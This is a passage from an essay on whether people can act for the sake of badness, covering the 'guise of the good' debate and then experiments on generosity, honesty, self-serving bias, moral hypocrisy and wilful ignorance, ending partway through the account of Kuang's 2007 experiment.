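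Stocker also describes accidie, a listlessness in which a person sees "all the good to be won" but lacks the will or strength to pursue it. Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good?*, notes that philosophers often cite it as a counterexample to the guise of the good. It is a weak counterexample because the thesis is that we want only what seems good to us, and a listless person may want nothing. Listlessness is a problem only for what Tenenbaum calls a more radical version, on which we also want whatever we judge to be good. Tenenbaum replies that listless people still have values but think the conditions for realising them no longer hold. A widow, for example, may think travel worthwhile only in her husband's company.

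Self-hatred is a better example, because the man who turns down the job does act. A defender can say that he thinks he deserves to be unhappy, so refusing seems just to him. This is probably true of many people who hate themselves. But someone can feel worthless without thinking that justice requires anything of him, and Stocker needs only a few such cases to make his argument.

### Velleman's argument

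Milton's Satan, in *Paradise Lost*, has lost his war against God when he declares "Evil be thou my Good". Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good*, tries to show how Satan could mean it. On his account, when we believe that a door is shut, we treat its being shut as a fact, and when we want it shut, we treat its being shut as something to bring about. Velleman accepts calling this second attitude "regarding it as good" if we mean nothing more. He thinks that his opponents slip from this harmless sense of "good" to the claim that we have judged the thing worth having.

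To show that the two are different, he compares believing with assuming. A woman can assume, for the sake of argument, that she is five inches taller than she is, but she can't believe it. Both involve treating the claim as true, but believing is also an attempt to get the truth right, so nobody can believe what is obviously false. If wanting were likewise an attempt to get right what ought to be brought about, nobody could want something while seeing it as bad.

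Velleman finds no reason to think that wanting is like this. He suggests that wanting differs from wishing and hoping because we want only what seems possible and hasn't happened yet, whereas we can wish for the impossible or hope that a friend has already arrived. We can want something in this sense without approving of it. He compares wants to a list headed "Things to buy". Such a list is a judgment about what to buy if it carefully records what a household needs, but not if someone wrote it as a fantasy to make a lottery ticket more exciting.

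Satan can pursue evil while still judging it to be evil. Velleman writes that Satan would be "just another well-intentioned fool" if he came to think that evil was really good.

Velleman then argues that people can also have perverse reasons. He imagines being so bitterly disappointed that he stays at home, keeps the shades drawn and smashes crockery. He smashes it because doing so is worthless, and in his mood that makes sense to him. If it seemed a good thing to do, even just for someone in despair, he would avoid it. He isn't trying to feel better, because that seems as absurd to him as everything else. Velleman concludes that people who act for reasons have to care about doing what makes sense, but not about doing what is good. In a note he limits his claim to what is possible in principle, and allows that some feature of human psychology might prevent us from having perverse desires.

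### What Satan might see in evil

Anscombe suggested what someone who says "Evil be thou my good" might find good about evil. Such a person might condemn goodness as "impotent, slavish, and inglorious" and value the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman replies that this person is "a rather sappy Satan", because he rejects goodness only out of love for liberty and glory.

Fremstedal sides with Anscombe. Satan can see his rebellion as evil in one respect and good in another, and prefer the freedom it gives him to anything God commands. He need not be a fool, because knowingly choosing a lesser good over a greater one is not a mistake about the facts. Nor need he be sappy, since a man who burned down a city to prove that nobody could stop him would be frightening even though he saw something good in proving it. The word "good" in Milton's line doesn't settle the matter. It suggests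 that Satan is choosing what to value rather than giving up on value, but Velleman takes it to mean only that evil is what Satan will now try to bring about.

Tenenbaum, whom Fremstedal quotes, asks why Satan shows no interest in foul-tasting food, badly played music or boring activities. These things are bad too, so someone attracted to badness as such should be at least somewhat attracted to them. Velleman could answer that Satan wants moral evil in particular, just as someone devoted to justice need not care about good cooking. That leaves the question of what moral evil has that bad music lacks. The obvious answer is that moral evil defies God, which brings us back to Anscombe. The man with the crockery is a better example for Velleman here, since the man might well choose stale bread and dull television programmes too.

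Fremstedal uses Kierkegaard to explain Velleman's man. People are bitterly disappointed only when they have lost something they valued. In *The Sickness unto Death*, Kierkegaard describes a "demonic" form of despair in people who want to create themselves and find that they can't. They refuse all help, keep their troubles to themselves and take pride in their suffering. They behave much as he does, but they still value their independence. Their example shows that people in despair can have values, but not that Velleman's man sees anything good in breaking each plate. To show that, Fremstedal would need to find the same pride in everyone who despairs. Kierkegaard also argues that nobody can break away from the good completely, but Fremstedal admits that this argument depends on Platonic and Christian assumptions that many people reject.

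Another way to save the guise of the good is to broaden it. Taliaferro and Knuths (2023), in *How Sinful Is Sin?*, defend a version on which people do what seems good to them or, failing that, what seems least bad. This would cover the man with the crockery if everything else seemed worse to him. But as Velleman describes him, he would avoid smashing plates if that seemed the least bad thing to do.

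### Can badness be a reason?

Raz argues more generally that people who act for reasons must have some grasp of what a reason is, and he takes it for granted that an act's being bad is no reason to do it. So if a man says he is doing something because it is bad, we can't take him at his word. We have to suppose that he sees some good in it, for example because he enjoys harming the victim or wants to shock people who disapprove.

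Raz allows for a possible exception, which he calls Luciferian. A person may understand that an act's badness can't be a reason to do it and want to defy that fact, as someone might want to add one to one without getting two. He does something because it is bad, to show that he can make badness a reason. He can't succeed, but he may come to believe that he has. If he really acts on that irrational belief, the guise of the good thesis needs an exception for him. But he may instead be deceiving himself, in which case his urge to defy moves him and the belief only disguises it. Raz thinks the thesis survives in that case, and he leaves both interpretations open.

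Few wrongdoers think about the concept of a reason, so the exception is small. But Raz's argument about everyone else assumes that a reason is something that makes an act worth doing. Velleman rejects that assumption, since he thinks it is enough that the act makes sense to the person, given his mood.

### Good or merely attractive

One can agree with Velleman that to want something is not to judge it good, and still think that whatever we want looks good to us. Hawkins (2008) defends this view of desire in *Desiring the Bad Under the Guise of the Good*, though she takes no position on whether everything people do intentionally seems good to them. She discusses Gary Watson's case of an exhausted mother who is bathing a baby that won't stop crying and for a moment wants to drown it. The mother doesn't believe that this would be good in any way. Some philosophers would say that she really wants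 relief from the crying, which is good. Hawkins thinks this changes the story, because the mother is tempted by drowning the baby, not by the quiet afterwards. On her account, something about the drowning itself looks good to the mother, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight.

Hawkins also explains why acting on a desire feels different from acting on an urge we can't understand, which she thinks feels mechanical and alien. But the mother wants something she knows to be bad, and its badness isn't what attracts her. To extend the account to Satan, evil would have to keep looking good to him while he keeps judging it bad. That is possible, but it is a less natural description of a lasting resolution than of a moment's temptation.

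Yao suggests giving up the appeal to goodness. She criticises defenders who say that a cruel man must see some good in his cruelty, such as exercising power or dominating others. If they treat the thesis as a purely formal claim, one that rules out no desire because of its object, they can no longer use it to explain why we understand some desires and not others. They would have to say that the man with the saucer of mud sees some good in it too. Tenenbaum himself, in *The Guise of the Guise of the Bad*, admits that the main replies to examples of perversity either undermine the reasons for holding the thesis or fail to do justice to the perverse motive. He still doubts that there are any convincing examples of people doing evil merely because it is evil.

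Yao argues instead that we can understand a desire if people are naturally attracted to its object, whether or not that object seems good to the person who wants it. Dominating someone could be attractive in this way, but a saucer of mud is not. This fits spite better than the guise of the good does, since most of us understand a spiteful neighbour at once, although he may be unable to name anything good about what he is doing. But Yao needs an independent way to find out what people are naturally attracted to. Otherwise she could call anything naturally attractive whenever somebody wanted it, and would have the same difficulty as the defenders she criticises.

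### Whims and ways of life

Sussman (2009), in *For Badness' Sake*, thinks that perverse acts are real but that nobody can live by them. He takes up Donald Davidson's example showing that the right belief and desire are not enough to make an act intentional. A climber wants to be rid of the companion on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that he loosens his hold. He didn't drop the man intentionally, because nothing was guiding what his hands did. Sussman says an intentional act needs a guiding concern, which makes some ways of doing it better than others and lets the person adjust as circumstances change. The concern need not be for anything good. Someone could set out to do something as disgusting as eating excrement, and do it carefully and persistently.

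Sussman argues that a lasting commitment requires more, because people have to explain their aims to others, ask for help and answer objections. If someone could do all this on behalf of badness, he would have turned it into his own idea of the good, and if he couldn't, he would lose sight of what he was trying to do. So Sussman thinks the guise of the good is true of human conduct in general but not of every act.

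In later work, according to Fremstedal, Sussman treats diabolical evil as a whim that breaks off our pursuit of the good. Fremstedal objects that whims may not be intentional, in which case they don't threaten the thesis, and that there is nothing especially diabolical about a whim. The first objection holds for an idle impulse but not for Augustine's theft, since the boys went to the tree in order to rob it and carried off a huge load of pears. If Sussman is right, they could have done that just because it was wrong, as long as they didn't try to live that way. Milton's Satan does try to, and he needs the other fallen angels to follow him, so he offers them reasons, including freedom and revenge.

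## How much people give up to do right by strangers

Most temptations offer some gain, unlike Augustine's theft. The shopper, for example, had to give up $30 to do the right thing. Since the 1980s, experimenters have offered people such choices in laboratories, hotels, banks and at least one bus stop. How generous or honest people look depends a great deal on how the experimenter sets up the choice.

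### What dictators give

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled more than 20,000 decisions from about 25 years of experiments in which one person, the dictator, decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. On average, dictators gave about 28 per cent. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, 17 per cent gave exactly half and 5 per cent gave everything. Those who gave anything therefore gave about 44 per cent on average, close to an equal split.

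In the standard dictator game, the stranger gets one dollar for each dollar the dictator gives up. If she always valued his dollars at less than her own, she would keep everything, and if she always valued them at more, she would give everything. Most givers give only part of the money, so something else must be affecting them, such as a dislike of being far ahead or a belief that half is the right amount.

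The sums are usually small, so people may be generous only because little is at stake. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, asked 1,195 people online to split £1. Some were paid for real, some had a one-in-ten chance of payment, and some knew that the money was imaginary. Average giving did not differ significantly between the groups, but choices clustered more around the equal split when the money was imaginary. The published version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), adds a repeat with £5 and 308 people, which found the same clustering.

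### Giving when one could also take

The economist John List doubted that dictators give because they care about the stranger. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007) describes four versions of the game that he ran with students at the University of Maryland in 2005. Both students in each pair had $5, and the dictator had another $5 to divide in 50-cent steps. In some versions the dictator could also take money from the other student. In the last version, both students first sorted mail for a charity for half an hour, and the experimenters told them they had earned their money.

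| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to the other student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Suppose a dictator in the first version gives $1, leaving herself $9 and the other student $6. If she gives because she prefers that outcome to having $10 while he has $5, she should still prefer it when she is also allowed to take a dollar. It would be odd to prefer giving a dollar to giving nothing, but prefer taking a dollar to both. Yet the share of dictators who gave anything fell by half when List added the option to take a dollar, and giving almost disappeared when he made the options symmetrical.

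List thinks people infer what others expect of them from the choices they are offered. When an experimenter hands a student $5 and asks whether she would like to share it, she can see that keeping it all is the most selfish thing she can do. If she can also take money from the other person, giving nothing looks quite decent. This counts heavily against reading the 28 per cent as a measure of how much people care about strangers. People seem to give much of it to avoid making the most selfish choice available, and they give less when more selfish choices are added. Dictators also give less when they can avoid learning how their choice affects the other person.

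The economist Nicholas Bardsley got similar results before List, with a game in which dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two. Engel reported that the option to take had no statistically significant effect, but when Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed his data in 2014, they found that it significantly reduced giving. The effect also depends on who receives the money. *On the interpretation of giving in dictator games when the recipient is a charity* (2023) reproduced List's result for anonymous partners, but when the recipient was a charity, people gave just as often whether or not they could take from it. The most common choice was to give the charity everything. People can evidently be generous when they see a reason to be, and there is little reason to give to an anonymous student who already has $5.

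The version of List's game with earned money gives more support to the view that people want to do right. Any of the dictators could have left the other student with nothing, but only 13 of 47 took any of the other student's wages. Few gave away any of their own, and 66 per cent neither gave nor took. In the same game with unearned money, the median dictator took $4.50.

### When nobody knows it is an experiment

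Every participant in those games knew that a researcher would look at the results. *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes how Winking and Mizer avoided this in Las Vegas. One accomplice stood near a bus stop, busy on his phone. Another approached someone waiting alone, said he was late for a ride to the airport, and asked if they wanted his $20 in leftover casino chips. In a second version, he added that the person could split the chips with "that guy however you want". In a third, he invited people to take part in a study, where they played the usual game. Sixty people received chips in the first two versions, and none gave any to the man on the phone. In their abstract, reprinted by Decision Science News, Winking and Mizer conclude that experiments may make people look substantially more generous than they are.

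This is unsurprising, since people don't normally share the cash in their wallets with passersby. The man on the phone had no claim to the chips and showed no sign of needing them, and giving him some would have meant interrupting his call. The experiment is good evidence that people don't give windfalls to passing strangers for no reason, but weaker evidence about what they do when acting selfishly would wrong someone.

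In *From the Lab to the Field*, Stoop (2012) put transparent envelopes in forty people's letterboxes in the Dutch city of Tilburg, as if they had been delivered to the wrong address. Each held two €5 notes and a card thanking a university volunteer for his services. To return the envelope, people had to post it or take it to the volunteer's house. Half of them returned it.

Stoop compared them with three other groups of forty, who knew that they were in an experiment and also had to post or deliver the envelope themselves. One was made up of students in a laboratory, one of Tilburg residents in a laboratory, and one of residents who read the instructions at home. All four groups returned similar numbers of envelopes, with nothing like the collapse seen in Las Vegas. But with groups this small he could have missed a moderate difference, and he calculated that confirming a gap of about five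 percentage points would take 1,296 people in each group.

The Las Vegas chips belonged to whoever accepted them, whereas the Tilburg money belonged to somebody else, whose name and address were on the envelope. Together with List's students, who mostly left earned money alone, this suggests that people are more reluctant to keep other people's money than they are eager to share their own. The shopper's $30 is an example of that reluctance. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, likewise found that dictator games predicted behaviour outside the laboratory much better when they included some of the real-world context.

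People also share large windfalls, at least with those close to them. In a study by Dwyer and colleagues, summarised by Healthcare Economist, two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each. On average, recipients spent more than $6,400 on things that benefited others, including nearly $1,700 given to charity. "Others" can include the recipient's own family and friends, so the figures are roughly what Hume would have predicted.

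### Lost wallets

The largest field experiment on honesty tested the kind of choice the shopper faced. Alain Cohn and colleagues handed in 17,303 supposedly lost wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries, and published the results in *Science* in 2019. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* describes the method. A research assistant gave the wallet to an employee at a bank, theatre, hotel, police station, post office or other institution, said he had found it in the street, and hurried off. The wallets were transparent, and each held a key, a grocery list and three business cards with the email address of an invented owner. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

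Employees emailed the owner about 40 per cent of the wallets with no money in them and 51 per cent of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, Cohn's team also handed in wallets containing $94.15. Employees there reported 46 per cent of the wallets with no money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with the larger one. Most of the 279 experts and 299 members of the public the researchers surveyed had expected employees to report fewer wallets as the sum rose.

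Suppose the wallet contains *M* dollars, the employee values each of the owner's dollars at *w*, and doing what she thinks right is worth *m* dollars to her, as in the trade-off games. Writing the email takes effort equivalent to losing *e* dollars. Keeping the money is worth *M* to her and returning it is worth *wM* + *m* − *e*, so she reports the wallet when *m* is greater than (1 − *w*)*M* + *e*. If *w* is less than one and *m* is fixed, people should report wallets with more money less often. They reported them more often, so for many of them *m* must have grown with the sum, and grown faster than (1 − *w*)*M* did.

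Follow-up surveys suggest why. People said that the more money a wallet contained, the more keeping it would feel like stealing. Concern for the owner also played a part. In some countries the team removed the key, which is valuable only to its owner, from some wallets, and employees reported those less often. PBS reports that neither fear of punishment nor hope of a reward could account for the pattern. But nobody has shown that it would continue at $10,000, and the employees were at work, where most people behave more carefully than they might alone on a pavement.

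Cohn's team counted emails and not returned wallets, so somebody could write to the owner and keep the cash. This seems to have been rare, because the researchers collected nearly 200 of the reported wallets in Switzerland and the Czech Republic and found 98 to 99 per cent of the money still inside. A more serious problem is that the experiment counts an employee who puts a wallet in a drawer for the owner to collect among those who did nothing. In China, where employees sent emails about only 10 or 15 per cent of the wallets, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and also checked whether the wallets could be recovered. They found similarly few emails but a much higher rate of recovery. The comparisons between countries are therefore unreliable as a ranking of honesty. The rise in emails with the amount of money is more trustworthy, because it appeared within 38 of the 40 countries,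 and money made little difference in the other two, Mexico and Peru.

Lost wallets come back about twice as often as people expect, according to *Caring and sharing* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the World Happiness Report. The expectations come from a 2019 poll that asked people around the world how likely they were to get a lost wallet back if a neighbour, a stranger or a police officer found it. The comparison with actual returns is rough, because the poll asked about several kinds of finder and Cohn's wallets all went to employees at work. But the experts who predicted the results of Cohn's experiment were also too pessimistic.

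### Lying for money

In a common test of honesty, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for higher numbers. Nobody can tell whether she lied, but the reports should average 3.5 if everyone is honest and 6 if everyone lies as much as possible. In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, which corresponds to an average report of roughly 4.1 on a six-sided die. Raising the stakes made little difference.

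An average like this could come from three honest people for every outright liar, or from a whole group that cheats slightly. Some people do seem to cheat slightly, since people report a five more often than a fair die would produce it, even though a six would pay more. Abeler and colleagues tested a range of explanations with new experiments and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Concern for reputation alone would give people no reason to report a one, and concern for honesty alone would give those who lie no reason to stop at five.

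These studies measure something narrower than concern for strangers, because the lie usually takes money from a researcher's grant. But they do show that many people will give up money to avoid a small wrong that nobody could trace to them.

Some of the best-known findings about honesty have failed to replicate or been retracted. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people fill in forms more truthfully if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers and two others failed to reproduce the effect in 2020. The following year the bloggers at Data Colada showed that one of the original experiments contained fabricated data, and the journal retracted the paper. A 2008 finding that people cheat less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments failed to replicate in a large joint study ten years later. In 2023 *Psychological Science* retracted *Evil Genius?*, a 2014 paper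 linking cheating to creativity. People still cite these papers, but they are not evidence for or against human honesty.

### The price of a stranger's pain

Money is a mild test, since a stranger who misses out on a few dollars isn't much worse off. The psychologist Molly Crockett and her colleagues used electric shocks instead, in *Harm to Others Outweighs Harm to Self in Moral Decision Making* (2014). Participants were paired but never met, and one person in each pair was the decider. The experimenters adjusted the shocks to each person's pain threshold, so that they hurt but were bearable. The decider chose repeatedly between fewer shocks with less money and more shocks with more money. She always received the money, but the shocks were for her in half the choices and for the other person in the rest.

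On average, deciders gave up about twice as much money to spare the stranger a shock as to spare themselves one. In a later experiment by Crockett's group, participants who had taken a placebo gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. If those amounts reflect how much each person's pain mattered to them, the stranger's pain counted for about a quarter more than their own.

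That looks like saintliness, and it is hard to reconcile with List's dictators, who took most of a stranger's $5 when the rules allowed it. Volz and colleagues (2017) help to explain the difference. They also found that people give up more money to spare a stranger from shocks than to spare themselves, but participants were very unwilling to take shocks themselves so that the stranger would receive money. People seem most reluctant to profit from someone else's pain, which is different from putting the other person first. Even then, most deciders would give a stranger another painful shock for some amount of money, such as 50 pence.

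### Own payoff and a stranger's

These experiments don't separate the possible motives for giving. A dictator who shares may care about the stranger, dislike being ahead of him, or feel obliged. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2026), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tried to separate the first two. In the usual game the total is fixed, so a dictator who is ahead and gives a dollar both makes the stranger richer and narrows the gap between them. They instead drew all four payoffs at random from one to five, which produces 625 possible games, some of which distinguish the two motives. For example, someone choosing between three points each and three for herself with five for the stranger would pick the second option out of concern for him, but the first out of dislike of unequal outcomes.

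Their 73 participants were undergraduates who played online in groups of four to eight and met the same partners repeatedly. Each made about 60 choices and also predicted about as many choices by others. Stanley and colleagues then compared 526 formulas to find the one that best described what people did. In the winning formula, the value of an option to the chooser is

*s* × (her gain) + *w* × (the stranger's gain) − *a* × (how far she is behind) − *b* × (how far she is ahead).

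The two gains compare the option with its alternative, and the other two terms compare the players within the option. The formula raises each quantity to a power, which lets large differences count more or less than in proportion to their size. That gives seven numbers for each person, four weights and three powers. Earlier, *w* was measured against a weight of one on the chooser's own payoff, but here it has to be compared with *s*.

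Across all 73 people, *s* averaged 0.68, *w* 0.05, *a* 0.02 and *b*, the dislike of being ahead, 0.26. Suppose the average chooser can either take five points and leave the other person one, or give them both four. If we ignore the powers, she values the unequal option at −0.51: she adds 0.68 for her extra point, then subtracts 0.15 for the three points the other person loses and 1.04 for being four points ahead. She values the equal option at −0.68 + 0.15, or −0.53. That is almost a tie, and the equal option scores higher when the powers are included. Without the term for being ahead, she would easily choose the unequal option. Most of the generosity in these games therefore came from a dislike of being ahead, which Stanley and colleagues describe as a willingness to raise others to one's own level but not beyond it. In most earlier research, people had minded being behind more than being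 ahead.

Stanley and colleagues emphasise that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. That ratio is an average over the 30 people left after the researchers excluded everyone with a negative weight on either payoff, and a few participants with a tiny positive *w* can have enormous ratios that pull such an average up. On average, the same 30 people placed 75.5 per cent of their combined weight on themselves, which is closer to three to one. Dividing the average *s* by the average *w* for all 73 participants gives about fourteen to one. Self-interest clearly outweighs concern for strangers on every calculation, but nine to one is only one of several defensible estimates. None of them includes the dislike of being ahead, which also benefits the stranger.

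When participants predicted one another's choices, they somewhat overestimated how much others cared about strangers, predicting an average *w* of 0.15. They also expected others to mind being behind and not to mind being ahead, the reverse of what happened. So people are not always too cynical about one another, though they were about the wallets.

In a separate experiment on how people form these judgements, Stanley and colleagues had 83 participants watch four computer characters make choices, then predict what they would do next. The predictions best fit a model in which people place others on continuous scales of self-interest and concern for others, and adjust the estimate after each choice. This model did better than more than 15,000 models that sorted people into a few types. One of those, which divided everyone into good and evil, did worse than random guessing.

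### A third with a negative weight

The most surprising result is that a third of the choosers had a negative *w*. Taken at face value, this means they wanted a stranger to have less, apart from any wish to have more than him. Stanley and colleagues conclude that malice towards anonymous strangers is not rare, and that earlier researchers missed it because their formulas had no term for it. They accept that some of this apparent malice may be strategic, since players met again and could punish one another.

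Eleven per cent of the choosers put a negative weight on their own payoff. Stanley and colleagues read this as masochism or self-sacrifice, and point out that strategy can't explain it. Carelessness could also explain the result, because participants had eight seconds to compare four numbers and received course credit, so the points were worth nothing outside the game. Some may have clicked at random, or found it funny to lose.

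If those eight people's results are mostly noise, noise has probably produced many of the negative weights on strangers too. The average weight on the stranger's payoff is barely above zero, so a much smaller error can turn an estimate negative than for the weight on one's own payoff, which averages far above zero. Stanley and colleagues tested their method on simulated participants whose true weights they knew, and the estimates of *w* correlated with the truth at 0.86. Because the simulated weights ranged evenly from −1 to 1, that correlation implies a typical error of about 0.3, while the real participants' weights had a standard deviation of only 0.27. The real participants may have chosen less erratically than some of the simulated ones, which would make the errors smaller.

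Errors run in both directions, so some people who wished strangers ill will have come out as kind. The averages are more reliable than any individual's score, because errors of this sort largely cancel out. But the data can't show how many people are truly below zero. A different formula, which measures payoffs against a midpoint of three, also described half of the participants better, and the count might change with the formula.

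Stanley and colleagues call for paid participants in future studies. It would also help to give each person some of the same choices twice, because someone who takes a point from a stranger both times, for no benefit to herself, is unlikely to have done so by mistake. Experiments in which people can pay to destroy a stranger's money test for spite even more directly.

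## How self-interest bends moral judgment

The players in most of these games could see how each choice would affect the other person. In ordinary life, people often have to work out those effects, and decide what would be fair, while they have something to gain from the answer. For example, the shopper who wants the $30 also decides whether the stranger will miss it.

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memories for facts and rules that support it, and may combine these into new beliefs that support it further. A student who hopes to do well recalls more of her successes than her failures, and may form a theory about why someone with her personality is likely to succeed. She doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she could have argued for the opposite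 conclusion.

But the shopper can't believe just anything. Kunda thinks people try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept an unwelcome conclusion if they can't, so they believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". The shopper might remember losing $20 that nobody returned, and forget the man who once ran after her with a dropped glove. That could persuade her that people who drop money don't expect to see it again, but not if the stranger came back and asked her about it.

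In the 1970s some psychologists argued that people's prior beliefs could explain the evidence for this kind of reasoning. For example, someone who usually succeeds has good reason to blame a failure on bad luck, whether or not she wants to believe it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning interests at random, so that the people on each side start out with the same beliefs on average.

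### One case file and two ideas of fairness

In 1979 Messick and Sentis told some students that they had worked ten hours at a task while somebody else had worked seven, and told others the reverse. The seven-hour worker had earned $25, and the researchers asked how much the ten-hour worker should get. According to Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, students in the ten-hour role said $35.24 on average, and those in the seven-hour role said $30.29. Equal hourly pay would have given the ten-hour worker $35.71, and equal total pay $25. So students in the ten-hour role chose an amount close to equal hourly pay, while the others ended up about halfway between the two principles. Both principles are easy to defend, so self-interest can influence which one people favour.

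Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues studied the same bias in a mock lawsuit, which Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Two students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each said what a neutral third party would think fair, and guessed how much a judge who had read the same papers had awarded. A guess within $5,000 earned a dollar. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they failed to agree. Each $10,000 was worth one real dollar. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 stood.

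Plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants', though both had read the same pages and could earn money by being accurate. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were also much more likely to end up in a costly dispute. That doesn't show that the bias caused the disputes, because some people may be both overconfident and stubborn. The researchers therefore told half the students their roles before they read the file, and the rest only after they had read it and made their estimates. Those who learned their roles late had no side to favour while reading. Their estimates differed less, and they settled more often.

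This fits a finding that Kunda reports about accuracy. People who expect to defend their judgments to others think more carefully and make fewer of the usual mistakes. But in Philip Tetlock's experiments, telling people they would have to defend their judgments helped only if they heard it before they saw the evidence, and made no difference if they heard it afterwards, just before they answered. Motives seem to affect how people take in information, which is hard to redo. Rabin similarly suggested that moral education could improve people's conduct if a society got them to think about moral principles before they know where their interests lie, since they won't always be able to undo an impartial judgment later.

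The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles before reading. But the difference was much smaller, and their statistical analysis shifted most of the weight to the possibility of no effect. They still call the replication successful, partly because the effect they found came entirely from people giving more weight to the arguments on their own side.

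Warning people about the bias doesn't help. In earlier work, Babcock and Loewenstein found that students who had heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. Asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case works better. In a control group of 26 pairs, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. Among 23 pairs who had done this exercise, the gap was $4,676 and only one pair failed to settle.

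Listing a case's weaknesses may reduce bias less in judgments of fairness than in predictions. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, gave 468 law students a similar injury case. Those who listed weaknesses made less biased predictions of what a judge would award, but their opinions of what would be fair were no less biased. I suspect this is because a prediction can turn out wrong, while nothing forces people to give up a view about fairness. People's need for a justification, the limit Kunda identified, constrains them little when several justifications are available.

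Self-serving bias also seems to affect negotiators outside the laboratory. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which each side said which other districts made a fair comparison. The researchers found signs of self-serving bias in the answers and linked it to breakdowns in the talks. Autor points out that the study was not an experiment, and that negotiators may have named convenient districts as a tactic without believing the comparison was fair.

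Not all of this bias necessarily comes from self-interest. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had law students argue a real insider-trading case in class, acting for the government, for the defendant or as the judge. In an anonymous survey afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had argued against it. Most had learned their side no more than 40 minutes earlier. They gained nothing if their side was right, and reminding them that they were now neutral observers made no difference. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner found that people who had played a prosecutor or defence counsel stayed biased after they gave up the role, even when they could earn €100 for an accurate prediction.

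Engel and Glöckner think that people fit the evidence into a coherent story that favours one side, and then can't easily see it any other way. Spamann therefore prefers to call the bias "role-induced" rather than "self-serving". If they are right, just taking a side distorts our sense of what is fair, and money may add little. People in real disputes have both a side and something to gain, so they are unlikely to be any fairer than the students.

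### The coin and the mirror

Honest people can disagree about something as complicated as a lawsuit. Batson, whose experiments on empathy came up earlier, studied what people do when they can easily tell what is fair. In 1997 his group asked students to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to another student, who would believe that chance had decided. One task earned raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. The experimenters told the students assigning the tasks that most people thought it fairest to give both students an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin, and provided one.

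Ten of the twenty students flipped the coin, and nine of them gave themselves the better task. So did nine of the ten who didn't flip. With a fair coin, nine or more wins out of ten would happen about once in a hundred times. Batson calls the motive behind this moral hypocrisy, which means wanting to appear moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires.

These students had no audience, so if they were keeping up an appearance, it was mainly for themselves. *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* (Caviola and Faulmüller, 2014) describes two ways Batson's group thinks people manage this. They may misperceive their action as fair, for instance by deciding what heads meant only after the toss, or they may avoid comparing the action with their own standard. In a second series of studies, published in 1999, the group labelled the sides of the coin to show who would get which task. Most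 of those who flipped it still gave themselves the better task, so misreading the toss can't be the whole explanation.

The group also seated some students in front of a mirror, which tends to make people think about themselves. Those who flipped the coin there gave themselves the better task about half the time, as expected from a fair coin. The mirror seems only to have made the gap between their conduct and their standard harder to overlook, since it gave them no new information about fairness and didn't let anyone else see what they were doing. The groups were very small, and I would not rely on the exact figures, but the mirror result is the best evidence that these students held a standard of fairness.

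### Choosing not to know

The coin-flippers knew how the coin had landed, but people can also protect a good opinion of themselves by not finding out what their choices do to others, which researchers call wilful ignorance. Kuang and colleagues devised the standard test in 2007. One player, the dictator, chooses between $6 and $5 for herself, and her choice also affects a stranger's payment. Chance has already settled which of two payment schemes applies. In one, the stranger gets $1 if she takes $6 and $5 if she takes $5. In the other, the stranger's amounts are swapped, so taking $6 is better for both of them. She can find out which scheme applies by clicking a button, for free, and the stranger will never know whether she clicked.

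When dictators could see from the start that taking $6 would leave the stranger $1, about three-quarters chose $5 each instead. In another version, they had to click a button to find out what the stranger would get, and 44 per cent never clicked it. Among the dictators in that version for whom taking $6 did leave the stranger $1, fewer than four in ten chose the even split.

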